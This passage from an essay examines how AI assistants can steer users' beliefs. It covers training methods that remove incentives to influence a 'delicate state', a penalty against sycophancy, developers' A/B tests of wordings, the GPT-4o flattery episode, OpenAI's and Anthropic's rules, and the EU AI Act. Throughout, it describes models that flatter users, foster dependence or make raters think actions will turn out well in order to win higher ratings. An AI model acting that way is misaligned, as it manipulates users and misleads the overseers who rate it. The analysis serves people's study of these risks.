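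Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as an agent that doesn't *intend* to affect the delicate state. That is close to the test of whether a designer's purpose would fail if the bias disappeared. An assistant scored on how safe the woman feels needs her to feel safe to score well, while one scored only on whether it described the plans correctly does not, even if she ends up feeling just as safe.

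They also tested the method on a simulated recommendation system that earned a point for every click. By design, the simulated users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. Treating their preferences as delicate slowed the drift in them without making the recommendations much less accurate. But it didn't stop the drift, and even a system that picked topics at random caused some. So P2 held in the simulation too, because every available policy influenced the users. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but also describe a case in which the content a user finds most interesting happens to radicalise him.

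A pension assistant is supposed to change what a user believes about the plans, so a developer can't remove every reward for influencing her beliefs without also removing the reward for explaining the plans well. The developer would have to reward the assistant for helping her understand the fees, but not for how much she likes the answer. That is hard to do with a single thumbs-up, which mixes the two.

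Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address part of the problem in *MONA*, which applies the same kind of analysis to training by trial and error over several steps. At each step, an overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be later, and the system is never rewarded for what actually follows. They prove that a system trained this way has an incentive to control its present situation and reward, but not later ones. In conversation, this training would remove the incentive to make a user dependent now in order to get a better rating later.

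The method proposed by Farquhar and colleagues wouldn't help with the word "safe". They say it cannot prevent sycophancy in a single answer, and that it leaves an incentive to make a human rater *think* an action will turn out well. They tested it on programming, loan applications and a simple grid world, not on advice. They don't recommend it for present systems, because it may reduce performance while the risks it guards against are still limited.

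*From Constitutions to Control* uses a simpler method and changes the score directly. Because the researchers could see that one of their reward models rewarded sycophancy, they could penalise it. They measured how differently the models rated identical text depending on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. A larger penalty substantially reduced this gap for all three models. The penalty also worked on written arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. This method leaves the path from the user's feelings to the reward in place and penalises the assistant for using it. The developer therefore has to know which kinds of influence to penalise, a difficulty the 2022 proposal was meant to avoid.

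### Developers that test their wordings

A developer with many users can measure how its wording affects what they do. Suppose it tests two endings for answers about money, one that stops after the recommendation and one that also offers to compare the fees in more detail. It shows each to 100,000 people and finds that the offer makes conversations 8% longer.

Naïve Bill knew the effect of only one layout, but this developer knows the effects of both endings, so it is in Carolyn's position for this decision. By Ivanković and Moles's reasoning, users can't complain that the developer knowingly influenced them, but the developer must still answer for the ending it keeps, even if the offer first appeared by accident in a training run.

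The developer is like Carolyn only in part, because it chose which two endings to test from thousands of possible ones. It is therefore also like Bridget, who can predict the effects of several arrangements but not all of them. It can't claim it was forced to choose between these two endings, and a user could reasonably ask why it never tested one designed to help people decide and leave.

We can't tell from the test result why the developer kept the offer. The developer might have found that people who compare fees make fewer mistakes, in which case the longer conversations are a side effect. Or it might have kept the offer because longer conversations bring in more money, in which case it is relying on people's readiness to accept whatever comes next, as the subscription company does with its pale grey button. The developer is answerable either way, but only the first reason would satisfy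 someone who had just spent twenty minutes talking about fees.

Such tests can also mislead a developer that means well. In its May 2025 account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that the small group of users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It had measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A developer that tests only for approval learns which frame people prefer, but not whether that frame exploits a bias to win their approval. The expert testers' concerns gave OpenAI some reason to look further.

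### What the companies' rules and EU law cover

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, tells models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to be objective by default. Whether steering breaks the rule about agendas depends on its purpose. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, a business that builds on the model is also bound. It may change the assistant's style or give it a specialised role, but it may not present the assistant as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. The bank with the hidden instructions would break this rule.

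A frame that training reinforced because raters liked it may involve no agenda. Other parts of the Model Spec cover it better, because they concern the answer itself. Maginative reports that models may not steer users by selectively emphasising or omitting important perspectives, and the Model Spec also discourages sycophancy. Neither rule requires anyone to show how the answer affected the user. The objectivity rule is weaker than it sounds, though. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists it as a user-level rule, which means users can ask for something else.

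Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, puts more weight on the method of influence. It tells Claude not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Its version of the disclosure test is that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. It also asks for balanced information and neutral wording on contested political questions. A frame can break these rules whatever its purpose, even if it changes nobody's choice.

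The disclosure test may work poorly for frames that training selected. Reed could tell her patient why she chose her sentence, but a model may have no access to the reason that "safe" scored well. A model that sincerely reports no hidden motive would pass the test and still give the slanted answer. GPT-4o also showed that a company can publish a sensible rule and train a model that breaks it.

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding. Its bans on manipulative AI have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably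 likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can cover a system that no human intended to be manipulative, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025. For instance, a system may have learned manipulative techniques because they were rewarded in training on human feedback. The objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the company that provides the system, the business that uses it, or the system itself. If there is no such objective, a distorting effect is enough to satisfy that part of the provision. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* leaves authoritative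 interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. This resembles the distinction between a side effect and a means. A regulator could ask whether the system's score in training depended on distorting people's decisions. If it did, as with flattery that raised ratings, the behaviour is hard to call incidental.

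The Commission also notes in its guidelines that under EU consumer law even accurate information can be misleading because of how a company presents it, so a true statement is not automatically a defence. It adds that the Act's exemption for research and development before a product is released doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a developer that tries out wordings on its customers probably can't rely on it.

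Most slanted answers will still fall outside the ban because it requires significant harm. Suppose a frame moves the woman from Plan A to Plan B. If both investments grow equally before fees, today's contribution will be worth about 17% less after 30 years. That might count as significant financial harm, and the Commission considers how long a harm lasts and how many people it affects. But it also says the effect on each individual must be material. A frame that costs each of a million people ten euros would therefore probably be lawful under Article 5, even though they lose ten million euros in total.

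Those people might do better under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU consumer law that still applies to AI systems. It covers misleading business practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, and it doesn't require proof that the practice changed anyone's behaviour.
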